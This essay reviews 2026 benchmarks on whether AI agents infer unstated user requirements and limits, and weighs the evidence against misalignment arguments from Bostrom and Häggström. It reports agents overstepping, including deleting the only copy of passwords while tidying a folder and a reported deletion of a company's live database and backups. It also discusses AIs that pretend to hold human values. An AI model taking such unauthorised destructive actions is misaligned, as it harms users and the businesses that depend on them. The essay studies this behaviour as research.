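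Grace doubts that misaligned goals are as likely as the standard argument suggests. AI systems that learn to generate faces from pictures don't leave out the nose, and she thinks systems trained on human values might learn them about as faithfully, unless they only pretend to. This is a real argument against the "knows but does not care" scenario, but it concerns how well training passes on goals, and theory-of-mind scores have little bearing on that.

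An AI might also form a goal early in training, when it understands people poorly, and, for the reason Häggström gives, keep that goal after its understanding improves. It would then have a misread goal and excellent social skills, even if its abilities were well matched at every stage. This is less likely for language models, which usually learn most of what they know about people from text before post-training teaches them how to treat requests.

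Tracking matters to the version of the argument in which the AI misunderstands its goals, because strong tracking would make an extreme mismatch between social modelling and goal understanding rare. Suppose the two correlate at 0.8 across models and both follow a bell curve. Of the models two standard deviations above average at social modelling, only about 0.4% would then be below average at goal understanding. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 12%.

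A correlation compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether their understanding is good enough. If every new generation of models improved at both persuasion and noticing unstated limits, but reached human level at persuasion five years earlier, the correlation could be nearly perfect the whole time. Yet for those five years, the models would be better at persuading people than at understanding their instructions. Ruling this out requires measuring how well models handle incomplete instructions.

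### Requirements missing from the instructions

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 64 software and research tasks for agents, which are models that can read files, run programs and edit code. In its main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The user doesn't mention that each order must be charged only once, or realise that most of the timed-out payments went through. The request logs show that they did, but an agent that simply does what the user says will charge customers twice.

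Each task has five requirements that the agent can discover from the project. The user's short instruction covers none of them in 39% of tasks and never more than two. For comparison, the researchers also gave the agents instructions that spelled out every requirement. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which an agent met all five. With the short instruction, the agent could submit its work up to four times, and a simulated user described a problem after each failure.

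| Model | Full instruction | Short instruction, first try | Short instruction, within four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 |

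All eight models do far worse when the instruction is incomplete, losing 53 to 67 points on the first try. The measure is harsh because missing one requirement fails the whole task. Kimi-K3 completed only 22% of the tasks on its first try but met 69% of the individual requirements. When the researchers told it to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing further, it met 35%. It can therefore infer many requirements that the user never mentioned.

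Among the eight stronger models, those that did better with full instructions also tended to do better with short ones, though the two sets of scores were at very different levels. The rank correlation, calculated for this report from the table, is about 0.75, with a wide interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.95. Some correlation is inevitable, because both scores depend on being able to do the same tasks. The three GPT models come last even with full instructions, so the full-instruction scores don't rank the models by general capability. Four smaller models never succeeded with the short instruction, but three of them hardly ever succeeded with the full one, so their failures don't show whether they understood the user.

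It is less clear that the lower score measures a failure to understand people. The user in the payment example doesn't know that the timed-out payments went through, so the agent couldn't learn this by understanding him. It could infer only that he wouldn't want to charge customers twice, and that it should check. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and found that 72 came from mishandling the available evidence. In 21 of the 100, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. In another 25, it made up its own rule instead of using one that the project documented. These failures look more like poor investigation than a misreading of the user.

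### Unstated wishes on a simulated phone

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) used tasks that depend more on ordinary social knowledge. They gave 16 models 205 requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone, and the models could not ask the user questions. In one task, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The phone's audio is in stereo and much louder on one side. The model should notice this, switch to mono and centre the balance, even though the user mentioned neither setting.

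The share of scenarios in which a model met every requirement ranged from 4.9% for Gemma 3n E4B, a very small model, to 48.3% for GPT-5.2-pro. The results include five pairs in which one developer offers a stronger and a weaker model of the same generation:

| Stronger model | Passed (%) | Weaker model | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | GPT-5.2 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 |
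| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0 | Llama 4 Scout | 11.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.1 | GPT-OSS-20B | 9.8 |

The stronger model scores higher in all five pairs, which would happen only about 3% of the time if strength made no difference. Each gap is larger than the margin of error on either model's score.

Progress from one version to the next is much less regular. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 only 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did slightly worse than its general-purpose V3.1, and letting models think for longer made little difference. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter infer that this ability is distinct from general reasoning and may depend more on what developers emphasise in training. The drop after GPT-5 is too large to be chance and gives this inference some support. However, they didn't calculate a correlation with general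 benchmarks, and the overall ranking, from small open models at the bottom to leading commercial ones at the top, is what we would expect if scores tracked general capability.

The pass rates are also a poor guide to how often models miss unstated wishes in everyday use. The researchers repeatedly revised scenarios to make a leading model fail and discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed. This removed the cases that strong models understand best and probably narrowed the gap between strong and weak models, so the link with general capability may be closer than these results suggest.

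Many of the failures again came from not checking the available information. In 156 attempts that met only some of the requirements, common problems were acting without checking the calendar or current settings, and changing a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. A model that doesn't check the calendar may still be able to predict that people don't want their phones to ring during a meeting.

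### Whether overstepping shows misunderstanding

An agent given an incomplete instruction can fail by missing a requirement or by doing something the user never authorised. The second failure is closer to Bostrom's cases. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of system-administration task, such as deleting old branches of a code project, each worded in 32 ways. Some wordings named the exact object, and others used only a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects.

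The agent based on DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rates of both safe success (37%) and overstepping (46%). It acted in 83% of runs and asked the user a question in fewer than 2%. Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs and overstepped in about 27%. DeepSeek-v4 may have been just as aware that the instruction was ambiguous but more inclined to guess. The software running the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own program but only 11% in another, although the model's understanding was presumably the same in both. *AM-Bench* (2026) also finds that agents seldom ask for clarification when the limits of a task are unclear.

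Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found an even larger effect of the surrounding software. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and some agents delete the only copy of a set of passwords along with the rubbish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. This difference shows that the rate of overstepping is a poor measure of what a model understands. Even the low rate in OpenHands doesn't prove that the model knew the limits, since the program may have stopped it from acting on a mistake.

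Qu and colleagues also found that stating the limits in the instruction reduced overstepping from 16–21% to 0–4% in 76 scenarios with three models in Claude Code. This fits better with agents that don't work out the limits, or that treat anything not forbidden as allowed, than with agents that understand the limits and ignore them. Writing the limits down should have made little difference to agents that already knew them and ignored them. The effect may be smaller in general, because it shrank to 2.6 points for the one model checked on the full set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers also varied several other features.

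Real incidents are harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues describe one from 2026 at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment. The instruction didn't keep it there, and it deleted the company's live database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. The agent may have misunderstood how far its permission went, or it may have recognised the limit and given more weight to finishing the task, and the damage would look the same in either case.

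Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving a model two versions of the same scenario. In one, it could delete the password file while tidying. In the other, it would only answer whether the user would want the file deleted. A model that answers incorrectly has misunderstood what the user wants. If it answers correctly but deletes the file anyway, it either isn't aiming at what the user wants or fails to use that information when it acts. The second explanation is plausible because the models in Ackerman's game almost always answered correctly when he asked them directly what a teammate believed, but often failed to act on it. Reminding the model of its own answer before it acts would help to tell the two explanations apart. If it then leaves the file alone, it probably hadn't been using the information.

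### What the evidence says about each version

The claim that a superhuman manipulator would sincerely take "make people smile" to mean altering their faces requires the largest dissociation between modeling people and understanding goals. The evidence is against it. In both experiments on missing requirements, capable models inferred things nobody had told them, and the stronger model did better in all five pairs on the simulated phone. Experiments on models' internals also suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics share some machinery, although it may not be specifically social. This evidence doesn't rule out such a system, but it would be a sharp break from the pattern so far.

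A milder version of the argument requires only that an AI be worse at inferring people's goals than at other social skills. An AI could be as persuasive as a champion debater and understand most instructions, yet still miss an unstated limit often enough to cause serious harm. Current models already come close to this description. They can match or beat expert debaters, but the best model in the phone study failed more than half of its scenarios, though those scenarios were selected. The weak correlations between winning social games and judging privacy also suggest that respect for unstated limits may not improve as fast as other social skills. But these results come from different models and different tests. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to test the same models on theory of mind, persuasion and incomplete instructions, and compare their scores with people's on the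 same tasks.

Bostrom and Häggström defend a version in which the AI knows what people want but pursues something else. This version doesn't require theory of mind to lag behind general capability, so evidence that the two track each other doesn't affect it. It depends on whether training gives AI systems goals that differ from the intended ones, and whether those systems would then keep those different goals.
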